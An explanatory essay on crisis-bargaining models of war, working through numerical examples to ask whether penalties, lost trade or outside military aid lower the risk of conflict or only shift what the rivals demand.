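# Raising one side's costs of conflict or racing: does it lower the risk, or only change what rivals demand?

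## Why would a higher cost of conflict change anything at all?

Outside parties often try to prevent a fight between two rivals by raising the cost of fighting for one of them. A government may threaten to sanction a country if it invades its neighbour, or a trading partner may warn that an attack would end their trade. The penalty is meant to make the country facing it hold back. But its rival can see the penalty too, and has a reason to demand more from a country that now has more to lose from a fight. If the rival demands enough, that country may end up about as ready to fight as before, but over worse terms. The same worry applies to a race, in which rivals spend money and take risks to get somewhere first.

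Whether the worry is justified depends on how rivals bargain, and political scientists have a standard model for that. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces the approach back at least to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that most conflicts are at bottom bargaining situations. The usual statement of it comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. On an older view, states fight because victory is worth the price. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, think that the bargaining model has now displaced that view, and they point to the field's textbooks as confirmation. (Lake co-wrote one of those textbooks and admits to having been an early convert.)

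### The model

Two sides, A and B, want shares of something worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory. Let x be A's share, so that B gets 1 − x. If they cannot agree, they fight, and the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, which represent their relative power. Fighting also costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. A therefore expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA from a conflict, and B expects 1 − p − cB.

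Each of these amounts is a reservation value, the worst settlement that a side will accept. A rejects any share x below p − cA, and B rejects any x above p + cB, because that would leave B with less than 1 − p − cB. Both sides prefer any division between these limits to a fight. The range is cA + cB wide, which is the total they save by not fighting.

In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 if they agree on how, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than the gamble.

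The costs in this model are relative to the stakes, so when cB is 0.2, fighting costs B a fifth of what the whole prize is worth to it. A sanction of fixed size, such as a billion dollars of lost trade, therefore raises cB much more in a dispute over fishing rights than in one over national survival.

Fearon needs three assumptions to guarantee that the range exists. The sides must accept that there is one true probability of winning, even if their estimates of it differ. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And they must be able to divide the prize finely enough to land inside the range. This last assumption looks like the easiest to attack, since nobody can cut a throne or a holy site in half, but Powell replies that war over such a prize is in effect a lottery with the costs of fighting added. If war would give A the throne with probability p, both sides would do better to draw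 lots with the same odds and avoid those costs. The obstacle is trust, because the loser of the draw is likely to refuse to honour the result.

### Why anyone fights

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, it is hard to see why anyone fights. One side's strength or discontent does not explain much. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, shows that at most one side can prefer fighting to the present division, because the two sides' expected payoffs from conflict add up to less than 1. The other side then does better by giving ground. Even a side that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power. With p = 1, A still expects only 1 − cA from a war, so A would accept a little less than everything to avoid one. Something must therefore stop the two sides from finding a deal in the range, or from sticking to one, and the literature offers two main explanations.

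One is private information, which a side has about its own costs or strength and its rival can only estimate. Suppose A does not know how much B would suffer in a fight. A larger demand earns A more if B gives in, but it also raises the chance that B will fight. Fearon proves that if A's own costs are small enough, A's best demand carries some risk of war. B cannot remove that risk by telling A the truth. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a side gets better terms when its rival thinks its costs are low, so it has reason to under-report them and the rival has reason to discount what it hears. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning made little impression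 in Berlin.

The other candidate is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about anything. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they believed he would use the islands as leverage to press for more. The Winter War followed, though both governments would rather have avoided it. Powell finds that several varieties of the problem, including preventive war, share one mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so fast that the side growing stronger would want to reopen any bargain struck today.

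Neither candidate makes war certain. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, a penalty can at most change the odds of war, and the outcome of a single crisis is poor evidence of whether it did.

### A penalty when both sides know everything

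Now suppose neither problem is present, so each side knows the other's costs, power is steady and both keep their word. Let p = 0.5 and let fighting cost each side 0.2. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights.

B expects 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from a conflict. A therefore demands 0.7 and leaves B 0.3, which B accepts. B is indifferent at that point, but A could offer slightly more to make B prefer the deal. A also expects 0.3 from fighting, so the whole saving of 0.4 goes to A. Powell derives the general result that, with complete information, the side making the offer keeps everything the two sides save by staying at peace.

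A third party then announces that B will lose a further 0.1 if it fights. B now expects 0.2 from a conflict, so A raises its demand to 0.8 and B accepts again. The chance of conflict stays at zero, and the third party never has to carry out its threat. B still loses 0.1, the size of the threatened penalty, and A gains it.

This is the intuition behind the claim that such penalties only shift demands. How far the terms shift depends on who sets them. If B makes the offer, it gives A the 0.3 that A expects from fighting and keeps the rest, so B's own costs don't affect the offer. Slantchev assumes that the two sides split the saving from avoiding conflict evenly, which gives A a share of p + (cB − cA)/2, so raising one side's costs shifts the terms by half the increase.

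| How the sides settle | A's share before the penalty on B | A's share after it | Chance of conflict, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the offer | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Even split of the saving | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B makes the offer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

A cannot demand more than the whole prize. With even odds, A's demand reaches that limit once B's cost of conflict equals half the prize's value, and raising B's cost further doesn't change the terms.

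The example is limited evidence about preventing war, though, because its set-up removed both reasons for fighting. The chance of conflict was already zero, so no penalty could have lowered it. The example does show that the entire effect of an added cost can be a change in the terms of the settlement. It doesn't cover cases where A has to guess B's costs and B might refuse a larger demand.

### Four things an outsider can do

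In the example, B incurs the penalty only if it fights. Outsiders can influence a dispute in other ways, and people tend to call them all "raising the costs", although they affect different parts of the model.

An outsider can also change each side's chance of winning. Suppose it sends A weapons and p rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The range of acceptable settlements then moves from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between 0.4 and 0.8. If A makes the offer, it demands 0.8, the same as under the penalty, so somebody who saw only the settlement could not tell the two measures apart. They differ in the least A will accept. Weapons raise that minimum to 0.4 because A expects more from a fight, while the penalty on B left it at 0.3 and widened the range to 0.5. Lake and Wan say that relative power affects who gains more in a settlement and not the probability of war, which is what the example suggested about costs.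 Many real measures change both the chances of winning and the costs of fighting. An arms embargo on B, for instance, may lower its chance of winning and increase its losses if it fights.

Raising the cost of preparing is different again, because a side pays for its preparations before it knows whether it will need them. In a small model by Slantchev, both sides decide whether to arm and then evenly split the saving from not fighting. Suppose fighting costs the two sides the same, a side that arms alone wins with probability 0.7, the odds are otherwise even, and arming costs 0.1 of the prize. Both sides arm, because each would lose 0.2 of the prize by being the only one unarmed, more than the cost of arming. If an outsider raises B's cost of arming to 0.25, B does better not to arm. This shifts relative power toward A, whose share rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

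The last kind of measure imposes a cost that B pays even if the sides settle, an unconditional penalty. Call it k. B accepts a division that gives A the share x when

1 − x − k ≥ 1 − p − cB − k.

The k appears on both sides, so it cancels and leaves x ≤ p + cB, the same condition as without the penalty. With the numbers used above, A still demands 0.7. B receives 0.3, loses 0.1 to the penalty and is left with 0.2. B also had 0.2 under the conditional penalty, but this time A gains nothing from B's loss. Slantchev makes the same subtraction for the cost of maintaining an army, which a state bears in both peace and war. That cost makes the state poorer but doesn't change the range of acceptable bargains.

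The size of a penalty matters less than the difference between what B loses by fighting and what it loses by settling. If B believes that existing sanctions will stay whatever it does, they give it no reason to prefer a settlement. If it believes that settling will ease them and fighting will not, they work as a conditional penalty, even though they are already in force. Sanctions can also make B more willing to fight. Slantchev counts them among the burdens that a state may bear in peacetime, and a burden that victory would lift is a reason to fight. If B loses 0.1 under any settlement and nothing after a conflict, the largest demand that it will accept falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

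We therefore need to explain what a conditional penalty does in the ordinary case, where the rivals do not know everything about each other. When an outsider raises one side's cost of conflict, how much of the added cost lowers the chance of conflict, and how much gives the other side better terms?

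## How much of an added cost goes into demands, and how much into the risk of conflict?

When A has to guess B's cost of conflict, it can no longer add the full penalty on B to its demand and be sure that B will accept. The penalty can then lead A to demand more, and it can also make B refuse less often.

### A's choice

A again proposes a share x for itself, and B accepts or fights. A knows p, its own cost cA and any penalty k that an outsider has announced for B. It doesn't know B's cost cB, only how likely different values are. Let F(t) be the chance that cB is below t, and f(t) the density, which measures how likely cB is to be close to t.

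B gets 1 − x by settling and 1 − p − cB − k by fighting, so it fights if cB is less than x − p − k. Call this cut-off t. It is the highest cost at which B still rejects, and the chance of conflict is F(t). Rearranging gives

x = p + k + t.

In this equation, if a penalty raises k by 0.1 while p stays the same, the rise in the demand x and the fall in the cut-off t must add up to 0.1. Any part of the penalty that A doesn't add to its demand therefore lowers the cut-off, and with it the risk.

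To find A's best demand, suppose A asks for slightly more. It gains the extra amount whenever B accepts, which has probability 1 − F(t). But a B whose cost is right at the cut-off now fights, and A drops from p + k + t to p − cA, a loss of t + k + cA. The chance of meeting such a B is proportional to f(t). A should stop raising its demand when the gain and the loss balance, that is, when

(1 − F(t))/f(t) = t + k + cA.

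(Relative power p does not appear here, so a change in p alone moves the demand and leaves the risk where it was.)

For example, suppose p = 0.5, cA = 0.1, and cB is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.4. A can safely demand 0.50, which B would accept even if its cost of fighting were zero. If A demands 0.80, B fights three times out of four, and A expects 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50, the same as from the safe demand. A does best with a demand between these two. With this distribution the left side of the condition equals 0.4 − t, so 0.4 − t = t + 0.1, which gives t = 0.15 and a demand of 0.65. B rejects that demand with probability 0.15/0.4 = 37.5%, but A still expects about 0.56 on average, or about 0.06 more than from the safe demand.

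### The same penalty on B and on A

An outsider now announces that B will lose a further 0.1 if it fights. If A kept its demand at 0.65, B would refuse only if its cost before the penalty were below 0.05, and the risk would fall to 12.5%. But A also takes the penalty into account. Its new cut-off solves 0.4 − t = t + 0.1 + 0.1, so t = 0.10. A raises its demand to 0.70, and the risk is 25%. The larger demand cancels half of the drop in risk that the penalty would have caused had A's demand stayed the same.

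Suppose the outsider threatens A instead, raising cA to 0.2. Nothing changes for B, but a refusal now hurts A more, so A demands less to avoid one. A demands 0.60, and the cut-off and the risk are again 0.10 and 25%.

The risk is the same because k and cA enter A's condition only as a sum. The demand differs because k also enters the equation for x, while cA does not, so whether the demand rises or falls depends on who bears the cost.

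| Penalty for fighting | A's demand | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| 0.1 on B | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.1 on A | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.1 on each | 0.65 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 on B | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.4 on B | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.3 on A | 0.50 | 0 |

The two sides will care a great deal about which of them the outsider threatens. B gets 0.38 on average if there is no penalty, 0.31 if the penalty is on B, and 0.41 if it is on A. An outsider who wants to lower the risk without rewarding the side making demands would do better to threaten that side, or both equally.

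If the outsider carries out its threat, each conflict costs 0.1 more, so the two sides also save less than the fall in the risk of conflict from 37.5% to 25% suggests. The average loss to A and B together falls only from about 0.066 to about 0.063.

Could the larger demand ever cancel the whole effect, or more than the whole? It cannot do more, whatever the distribution of B's costs. A's expected payoff is

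p − cA + (1 − F(t)) × (t + k + cA).

If k goes up a little, this payoff rises by that amount multiplied by 1 − F(t), the chance that B accepts, so it rises more at lower cut-offs. A bigger penalty can therefore lead A to choose a lower t, but never a higher one. The same holds for cA, because the first part of the expression falls equally at every t. The argument requires the penalty to be public and the same for every B that A might be facing. A penalty that multiplies B's own unknown cost doesn't meet this condition and can lead A to choose a higher t.

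At k = 0.3 the cut-off reaches zero, so A demands 0.80 and every possible B accepts, which removes the risk of conflict. If an outsider raises the penalty on B further, A's demand rises by the full increase, as it did when A knew B's cost, until A demands the entire prize. If the penalty is on A instead, A already makes the safe demand of 0.50 at this point and has no reason to go lower, so a larger penalty changes neither the demand nor the risk.

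### Why the split isn't always even

The penalty splits half and half because the distribution is uniform, so (1 − F(t))/f(t) falls by as much as t rises. Other distributions split it differently.

Suppose that B's cost follows an exponential distribution with the same average as before, 0.2. Low costs are now the most likely, and higher ones become steadily less likely, with no upper limit. For this distribution (1 − F(t))/f(t) equals the average cost at every t, so A's condition becomes 0.2 = t + k + cA. With cA = 0.1 and no penalty, t is 0.10, the demand is 0.60 and the risk is 39%. A penalty of 0.05 on B lowers t to 0.05 and the risk to 22%, but A's demand, p + k + t = 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05, is still 0.60. Raising the penalty lowers only the risk until k reaches 0.1, where the risk is zero. A raises its demand only if the penalty goes above that.

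The opposite can also happen. Let B's cost be either 0 or 0.2, with equal odds, and keep cA at 0.1. A's sensible choices are to demand 0.50 and have peace for certain, or to demand 0.70 and fight half the time. A takes the gamble because it gives 0.55 on average. If a penalty k adds 0.05 to B's cost, the safe demand rises to 0.55 and the risky one to 0.75. The gamble is still better, so A's demand rises by the full 0.05 and the risk of conflict stays at 50%. A penalty this small changes only what A demands. A larger one can also remove the risk, because A collects the added amount every time if it makes the safe demand, but only half the time if it gambles. Once k passes 0.1, A switches to the safe demand. At k = 0.15, it demands 0.65 and B always accepts, so the risk falls to zero and the demand is lower than it was with no penalty.

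The split between demands and risk depends on how many more refusals A would provoke by asking for a little more. If A thinks B is one of a few distinct types, a small penalty may not reduce the risk of conflict at all, while a slightly larger one may reduce it a lot. Governments don't write down a distribution of their rival's costs, so outsiders can't determine the split. An even split is only a reasonable first guess.

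### The dispute over trade

Political scientists argued over this result in connection with trade. If a war would end trade between two countries, each has more to lose by fighting. A benefit that B keeps by settling and loses by fighting works exactly like a conditional penalty on B. Many writers had thought this loss of trade, the opportunity cost of war, explained why countries that trade heavily seem to fight less.

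*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) accepts that trading countries fight less but rejects the explanation that they do so to avoid losing trade. Gartzke had already argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that any factor both sides know before a war can become part of the terms of a settlement that averts it. *Investing in the Peace* applies this argument to trade, using the $100 prize and even odds of Fearon's example. A's cost of war is $20, and B's is anywhere from $0 to $40. In their solution, A offers B $30, and B fights if its cost is below $20, which happens half the time. Now suppose each side also gains $10 from trade as long as there is peace. A "simply demands commensurately more" and cuts its offer to $20. With the $10 from trade, peace is still worth $30 to B, so B still fights half the time.

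Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found that $30 wasn't A's best offer without trade. It gives A an expected $50, while an offer of $40 would give it $52.50, because B would then accept three times out of four. So even without trade, the risk should have been 25%, not 50%. With trade, counting A's own gain from it, the offer of $20 is worth $60 to A, while an offer of $40 is worth $70, because B accepts it whatever B's costs are. A therefore offers $40 with or without trade, and trade cuts the risk from 25% to zero, even though the example was meant to show that A's demand absorbs the cost of lost trade.

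Gartzke and colleagues made the mistake when they worked out A's offer. Their proof takes B's gain from fighting, averaged across all the Bs that A might face, sets it to zero and solves for the offer. This forces the average B to be indifferent between accepting and fighting, so with a uniform distribution half of the possible Bs refuse, whatever the value of trade. The calculation leaves out A's own stake in avoiding a refusal, even though A chooses the offer.

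Polachek and Xiang then solve a general version, in which B's cost is uniform between 0 and 1 and the two sides gain bA and bB from trade. The chance of war is

(1 − cA − bA − bB)/2,

or zero if this is negative. It depends on the sum of the benefits, and A's offer to B changes by half of the difference, (bA − bB)/2. If A gains more from trade than B does, A offers B better terms than before. Even if only B gains, A cuts its offer by just half of B's benefit.

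Their correction leaves another problem in the appendix to *Investing in the Peace*, where B's private information is how much it values the prize, and both sides know its cost of war. In the proof, B again rejects A's offer half the time. But A's best offer in this version is one that even the B who values the prize most will accept, so war never occurs, with or without trade. We therefore can't use this version to learn whether trade prevents war.

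So the claim that opportunity costs generally cannot deter is wrong as a matter of theory. But not every added cost lowers the risk. In Polachek and Xiang's formula, every added dollar of trade does lower it, though that result also depends on the uniform distribution. In the two-value example above, a small penalty went entirely into the demand and left the risk unchanged. In general, a public loss of fixed size never raises the risk in this model, and it lowers the risk if it is large enough.

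Gartzke and colleagues allowed for one kind of exception. If B's costs ranged from $50 to $90 in the same example, B would expect to gain nothing from a war and would concede whatever A asked. They thought trade would rarely matter that much except in minor disputes. In the corrected example, a loss of only $10 on each side is enough.

The paper's own explanation of why trading countries fight less is signalling. B can cut off trade before A makes its offer. If B expects to fight, it will lose the trade anyway, so it gives up less by cutting it early than it would if it meant to settle. A therefore infers from the cutoff that B probably has low costs of war, and makes a better offer. One of the paper's examples is the Agadir crisis of 1911, a dispute between France and Germany over Morocco. France and Britain withdrew funds from German banks, a financial crisis followed in September, and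 Germany gave way in November. The paper interprets the withdrawals as a signal of how determined France and Britain were. But they also hurt Germany directly, which could have given it a reason to settle even if it had learned nothing new about its opponents, so the case is consistent with both explanations.

Polachek and Xiang reply that signalling also depends on opportunity costs, because A would learn nothing if a worthless trade were cut off. That seems right, but the two explanations still differ. Signalling lowers the risk because A learns something about B. A learns nothing about B's own costs from a penalty that an outsider announces, and B can't use the penalty as a signal unless B can somehow bring it on early. The penalty's effect has to come through A's calculation about refusals.

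### Hidden costs and announced costs

The claim that a side with privately high costs fights less often than it would with low costs is easily confused with the claim that a publicly announced cost makes fighting rarer.

In the running example, A demands 0.65 when there is no penalty, which leaves B 0.35. If B's own cost of conflict is 0.16, it settles, because fighting would give it 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. When there is an announced penalty of 0.1, A demands 0.70, which leaves B 0.30. If B's own cost is 0.06, it would again lose a total of 0.16 by fighting and expect 0.34, so it fights. B has the same amount to lose in both cases, but it fights in the second because A knows about the penalty and demands more.

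Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that the statement about private costs holds in any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, provided that both sides know the odds of victory and only the costs are private. The proof relies on each side being able to bluff. A given settlement is worth the same to a high-cost B as to a low-cost B, and the two differ only in how much a conflict would hurt them. If the high-cost B fought more often because doing so got it better terms, the low-cost B would gain even more by copying it, since fighting hurts it less, so this could not be an equilibrium. Fey and Ramsay find the same pattern in otherwise very different models, including one in which the sides trade offers and one in which each waits for the other to give in.

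*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) extends this to leaders who bear more or less of the cost of war than their citizens do. If the leader does the bargaining, the relevant cost is the leader's own, so a penalty that falls mostly on the public may add very little to the leader's k.

None of this shows what an announced penalty does. The theorem compares different Bs in the same game, while a penalty changes the game, because A knows about it and adjusts. In the faulty solution by Gartzke and colleagues, Bs with low costs fight and Bs with high costs give in, just as the theorem requires, yet trade has no effect on the overall risk. They also cited a 1990 proof by Jeffrey Banks as evidence that their results held for a whole class of bargaining games. But as Fey and Ramsay summarise it, Banks's result also compares types, showing that the stronger the informed country is,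 the more it gets from a peaceful settlement. It can't show that a change in everybody's costs leaves the risk unchanged.

The statement about private costs assumes that a crisis ends in either war or peace. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, allow for measures in between, such as cyberattacks and support for rebels. They find that when such measures are available, a side that privately expects more from war may be less likely to go to war, or may get a worse settlement.

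### Does it matter how the sides bargain?

So far, A makes one offer that B can only accept or refuse. Real negotiations involve counteroffers, mediators and delays, and it would be a problem if the result held only without them.

*Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel 2019) shows that when one side has private information, every equilibrium outcome across a very wide range of bargaining procedures has the same risk of war and the same terms as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. This is again because B can bluff. If two types of B with different costs both settle, they must get the same terms, or the one with the worse deal would copy the other. So all the types that settle accept one division, and those with too little to lose from fighting refuse it. Delay doesn't help A tell these types apart. In the versions with costly delay, the game ends right after the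 first offer.

The equation x = p + k + t therefore holds in all these procedures, as long as some Bs fight and others settle. The B at the cut-off must be indifferent between fighting and settling, so an added cost must raise the demand, lower the cut-off, or both. But the condition derived earlier for choosing the cut-off may not hold, because it describes only A's best ultimatum, and the outcome of another procedure may match an ultimatum that A would not have chosen.

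Suppose B makes the offer in the running example. B knows A's cost, so it again offers A exactly what A expects from fighting. There is then no risk of conflict, so a penalty on B can't reduce it. A penalty on A would only lower A's share.

Or suppose an arbitrator proposes an even split when each side has an even chance of winning. Both sides prefer this to fighting at any positive cost, so a penalty on either of them changes neither the risk of war nor the terms. Fey and Ramsay use a procedure like this to prove that uncertainty about costs doesn't have to lead to war. They also show that if each side's cost could be as low as zero, any procedure that always avoids war must give each side, on average, a share equal to its chance of winning, whatever its private costs. A side can therefore gain better terms from having lower costs only if there is some risk of war.

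The arbitrator's proposal gives A 0.50, less than the 0.56 A expects from its own best demand. Fey and Kenkel find that a side that could choose the procedure alone would choose an ultimatum, or something with the same result. The trade-off between demand and risk therefore matters most when the side that is unsure of its rival's costs also controls the negotiation. If it has to share control, a penalty on its rival may well change the terms less, and there may be less risk for the penalty to remove.

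Fey and Kenkel also looked at real crises and found no significant link between issuing an ultimatum and escalation, although earlier work had suggested that ultimata were especially likely to end in war. They had predicted this, reasoning that states choose whichever procedure suits them best and that all the best procedures carry the same risk. The finding is weak support for their prediction, since noisy data would also produce this result.

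The equivalence result doesn't cover procedures with an element of chance, such as brinkmanship, in which a side deliberately risks events getting out of hand. It also doesn't cover surprise attacks, where how a side bargains affects how well it would do in the war. And it assumes that only one side has private information.

Fey and Ramsay find that war is much harder to rule out when the sides are also unsure of each other's strength, and not only of each other's costs. For example, if each side is as strong as its rival thinks possible, and each privately expects to win with probability 0.65, their expected shares add up to 1.3 before costs, which is 0.3 more than there is to divide. If their combined costs of conflict are less than this excess, every procedure that leaves both sides free to refuse carries some risk of war. If the costs are higher, the proof no longer rules out a procedure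 that always keeps the peace, although the sides might not choose to use it. A penalty adds the same amount to the combined costs whichever side it falls on, so here too the possibility of avoiding war depends on the total and not on which side bears it.

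## When does outside intervention change only the terms?

When an outsider sends one side weapons, trains its soldiers or promises to join the fight, it changes relative power, p, but not the cost of fighting. Because the condition that sets A's cut-off does not include p, such help changes what A demands but not the chance of conflict. Political scientists call this result neutrality.

### Why the risk stays the same

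In the running example, A demands 0.65 and B refuses 37.5% of the time. Suppose an outsider sends A weapons that raise its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.55. If A kept its demand at 0.65, B would refuse only if its cost of fighting were below 0.10, and the risk would fall to 25%. But A also knows about the weapons, so it raises its demand by the same 0.05, to 0.70, and the risk returns to 37.5%.

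A flat penalty of 0.1 on B leads to the same demand of 0.70, but with a risk of 25%. The two measures differ in how much A loses if B refuses. Without either measure, A demands 0.65 and expects 0.40 from fighting, so a refusal loses it 0.25. With the weapons, A demands 0.70 and expects 0.45 from fighting, so it still loses 0.25 and has no new reason to be careful. The penalty leaves A's expected payoff from fighting at 0.40. If A added the whole penalty to its demand and asked for 0.75, it would lose 0.35 from each refusal. A therefore asks for only 0.70, and B refuses less often.

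The weapons amount to a transfer. Every possible B loses exactly 0.05, whether it settles or fights, and A gains 0.05 on average.

A's demand can therefore rise from 0.65 to 0.70 whether the outsider has removed a third of the risk or none of it. Critics who say an intervention merely encouraged one side to ask for more could be right about the demand in both cases. To tell whether the risk fell, they would need to know how often such demands are refused, or whether A now expects to do better in a fight.

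Neutrality also fails once p reaches 0.85, because A then demands the whole prize and cannot ask for more if its odds improve further. At p = 0.95, B refuses only if its cost is below 0.05, so the risk is 12.5%. If an outsider raises B's chance of winning from 5% to 15%, A still demands the whole prize, so the terms don't change, but the risk rises to 37.5%.

### Where the idea comes from

Wittman's *How a War Ends* (1979) is an early version of this argument, applied to wars that have already started. In its model, fighting stops only if both sides expect to do better from a settlement. Wittman shows that raising one side's probability of winning may not make a settlement more likely, because that side will hold out for better terms while its opponent becomes ready to accept worse ones. He also finds that reducing hostilities can prolong a war by making a settlement less likely. This is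 consistent with the model, in which lower costs of fighting give both sides less reason to stop.

In the appendix to his 1995 article, Fearon proved that, before a war, any rise in A's chance of winning, p, raises A's best demand, x, equally and leaves the risk of war unchanged. This is because the condition for the best demand contains x and p only as the difference x − p. He had reached the same conclusion by 1992 in a conference paper. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) cites that paper for the finding that the probability of war is "completely insensitive" to the distribution of power.

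If B becomes weaker, it is more likely to accept any given demand, but A will also demand more. In Fearon's model, these two effects cancel. Powell points out that each side of an old argument about the balance of power had identified one of them. One school held that an even balance keeps the peace because it restrains everybody's demands, while the other held that a large imbalance keeps the peace because the weaker side would be foolish to fight.

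The cancelling depends on A being free to change its demand. By contrast, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, Powell (1996) mentions a model of lawsuits by Cooter, Marks and Mnookin in which the litigants do not bargain strategically. In that model, anything that raises what one litigant expects from a trial makes a settlement less likely.

Powell's own model of war restores part of that effect. Two states take turns making proposals, and the existing division stands until they agree on a new one or one of them attacks. Let A currently hold a share q of the territory, and let each side believe that the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If g is the gap between p and q, whichever is larger, the chance of war is

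g − g²

as long as g is no more than one half. For larger gaps it stays at 25%. War is least likely when each side already holds about what it could expect to win by force.

Suppose A holds half the territory but would win a war with probability 0.7. The gap between A's chance of winning and its share of the territory is 0.2, and the risk of war is 16%. If an outsider arms B and lowers A's chance of winning to 0.6, the risk falls to 9%. If the outsider arms A instead and raises that chance to 0.8, the risk rises to 21%. The same quantity of weapons can therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on whether it moves the odds toward the existing division or away from it.

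The reason is that B, who would lose territory in any revision, doesn't have to offer one. Take a B whose own cost of war is 0.5. While the gap is below 0.25, B does best to keep the existing division and risk an attack. It doesn't improve its offer as A gets stronger, so the risk of war grows with the gap. Once the gap passes 0.25, B starts to make concessions, and it matches each further gain in A's strength with another concession. The risk for this B then stays at 25%, and neutrality holds again. Lake and Wan's claim that power doesn't affect the probability of war is therefore a better fit for a dispute in which someone is already revising the terms than for one in which the holder of the territory can leave them unchanged.

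Powell reviewed the statistical studies of past wars available in 1996. Some linked peace to an even balance of power, some linked it to an imbalance, one found different relations in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and some found no significant relation. The studies generally did not account for how satisfied each side was with the existing division, which Powell thinks may explain part of the disagreement. If it does, we can learn little from the mixed results about whether power matters in any particular dispute.

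### A state, a minority and a foreign supporter

The most direct application to outside help is *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention* (Cetinyan 2002). Cetinyan studies a state, an ethnic minority living in it, and an outside party that might intervene on the minority's behalf. He starts from the finding that relatively weak groups mobilise and rebel about as often as strong ones. This makes the weak groups look irrational, because if groups rebelled when they thought they could win, strong groups should rebel more often.

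Cetinyan argues that the state, the group and the group's potential foreign backer all act strategically. The state therefore considers the group's strength, including any help the group could get from abroad, when deciding how to treat it. The group's strength should then affect how the state treats it, but not how likely it is to rebel.

In the running example, let A be the state, B a minority and x the state's share of whatever they dispute, such as land or tax revenue. A neighbouring country promises to help the minority if it rebels, which cuts the state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4. The state lowers its demand x from 0.65 to 0.55, so the minority's share under a settlement rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The minority rebels 37.5% of the time with or without the promise. A weak minority without foreign support gets a harsher offer, but refuses it just as often as a strong minority refuses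 a generous one.

Cetinyan's second prediction is that worse mistreatment by the state should not go together with more outside intervention, which is surprising if we think of intervention as a response to abuse. The reason is that a state that foresees intervention has an incentive to treat the group better in the first place, while it can be harsh with groups that nobody is likely to defend.

He reports support for the model in Minorities at Risk, a data set begun by the political scientist Ted Gurr, which records how governments treat minorities and whether those minorities protest or rebel. The predicted lack of a link between power and rebellion is hard to confirm, because poor measures of power could produce the same result. Testing both parts of the prediction on the same data is more informative. If power goes with better treatment but not with more or less rebellion, bad measurement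 is a less convincing explanation for the missing link, since it would tend to hide the link with treatment as well.

The selection of groups can also bias such data. Gurr's project looked for minorities that suffered discrimination or had organised politically, so it might have missed groups that were treated well because they had a powerful foreign supporter. Outsiders also choose whom to help. If they prefer groups that are already close to revolt, support and rebellion will occur together even where support has no effect on the risk, while a preference for groups that are likely to settle could hide a real effect. A later study, *Ethno-nationalist Triads* (2009), finds that ethnic kin abroad are more likely to raise the risk of conflict when the excluded minority is relatively large, which is hard to reconcile with the view that outside support changes only the terms.

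The theory applies only if the state knows about the support. Suppose the neighbour makes the same promise in secret. The state still thinks the odds are even and demands 0.65, while the group expects to win with probability 0.6. The group now rebels if its cost is below 0.25, so the risk rises from 37.5% to 62.5%. Secrecy turns a dispute with private costs into one with private strength, which Fey and Ramsay found to be much more dangerous. Covert aid is common, so this exception may matter a good deal in practice. A supporter who wants better terms for the group without a war should make its promise openly.

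Foreign support may also change what people want. *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War*, by Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth, models intervention as working through ethnic identification and polarisation, with foreign patrons emboldening local groups to pursue their aims violently. Cetinyan's prediction takes the stakes as given, but if foreign backing makes the group care more about them, its costs of fighting become smaller relative to the stakes, and the state may not know by how much.

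Cetinyan also sees implications for extended deterrence, in which one country threatens to fight on behalf of another. If neutrality holds there, the number of attacks on the protected country is a poor measure of how well the guarantee works. An enemy might attack as often as it would without the guarantee but demand much less in each dispute.

### Does it depend on how the sides feel about risk?

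Both sides in the running example are risk-neutral, so they value half the prize for certain as much as an even chance of all of it. Whether intervention changes only the terms depends on how the two sides' payoffs relate to each other, and risk-neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for that result.

Neutrality can survive even when neither side is risk-neutral. Suppose A dislikes gambles and values a share x at √x, so half the prize is worth about 0.71 to A. B likes gambles to a matching degree and values a share y at 1 − √(1 − y), so half the prize is worth about 0.29 to B. However they divide the prize, the two values add up to 1, just as the shares do in the running example, so the earlier calculations hold for the values. When p rises from 0.50 to 0.55, A's demand rises from about 0.42 of the prize to 0.49, and the risk stays at 37.5%. Such a perfectly matched pair is unlikely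 to exist.

Risk-neutrality isn't enough to ensure that intervention changes only the terms. Both sides in the running example are risk-neutral, yet the flat penalty lowers the risk because it takes 0.1 from B's conflict payoff without adding 0.1 to A's. A change in strength can also make one side's loss differ from the other's gain if it changes how much effort the sides put into winning, as it does in a contest.

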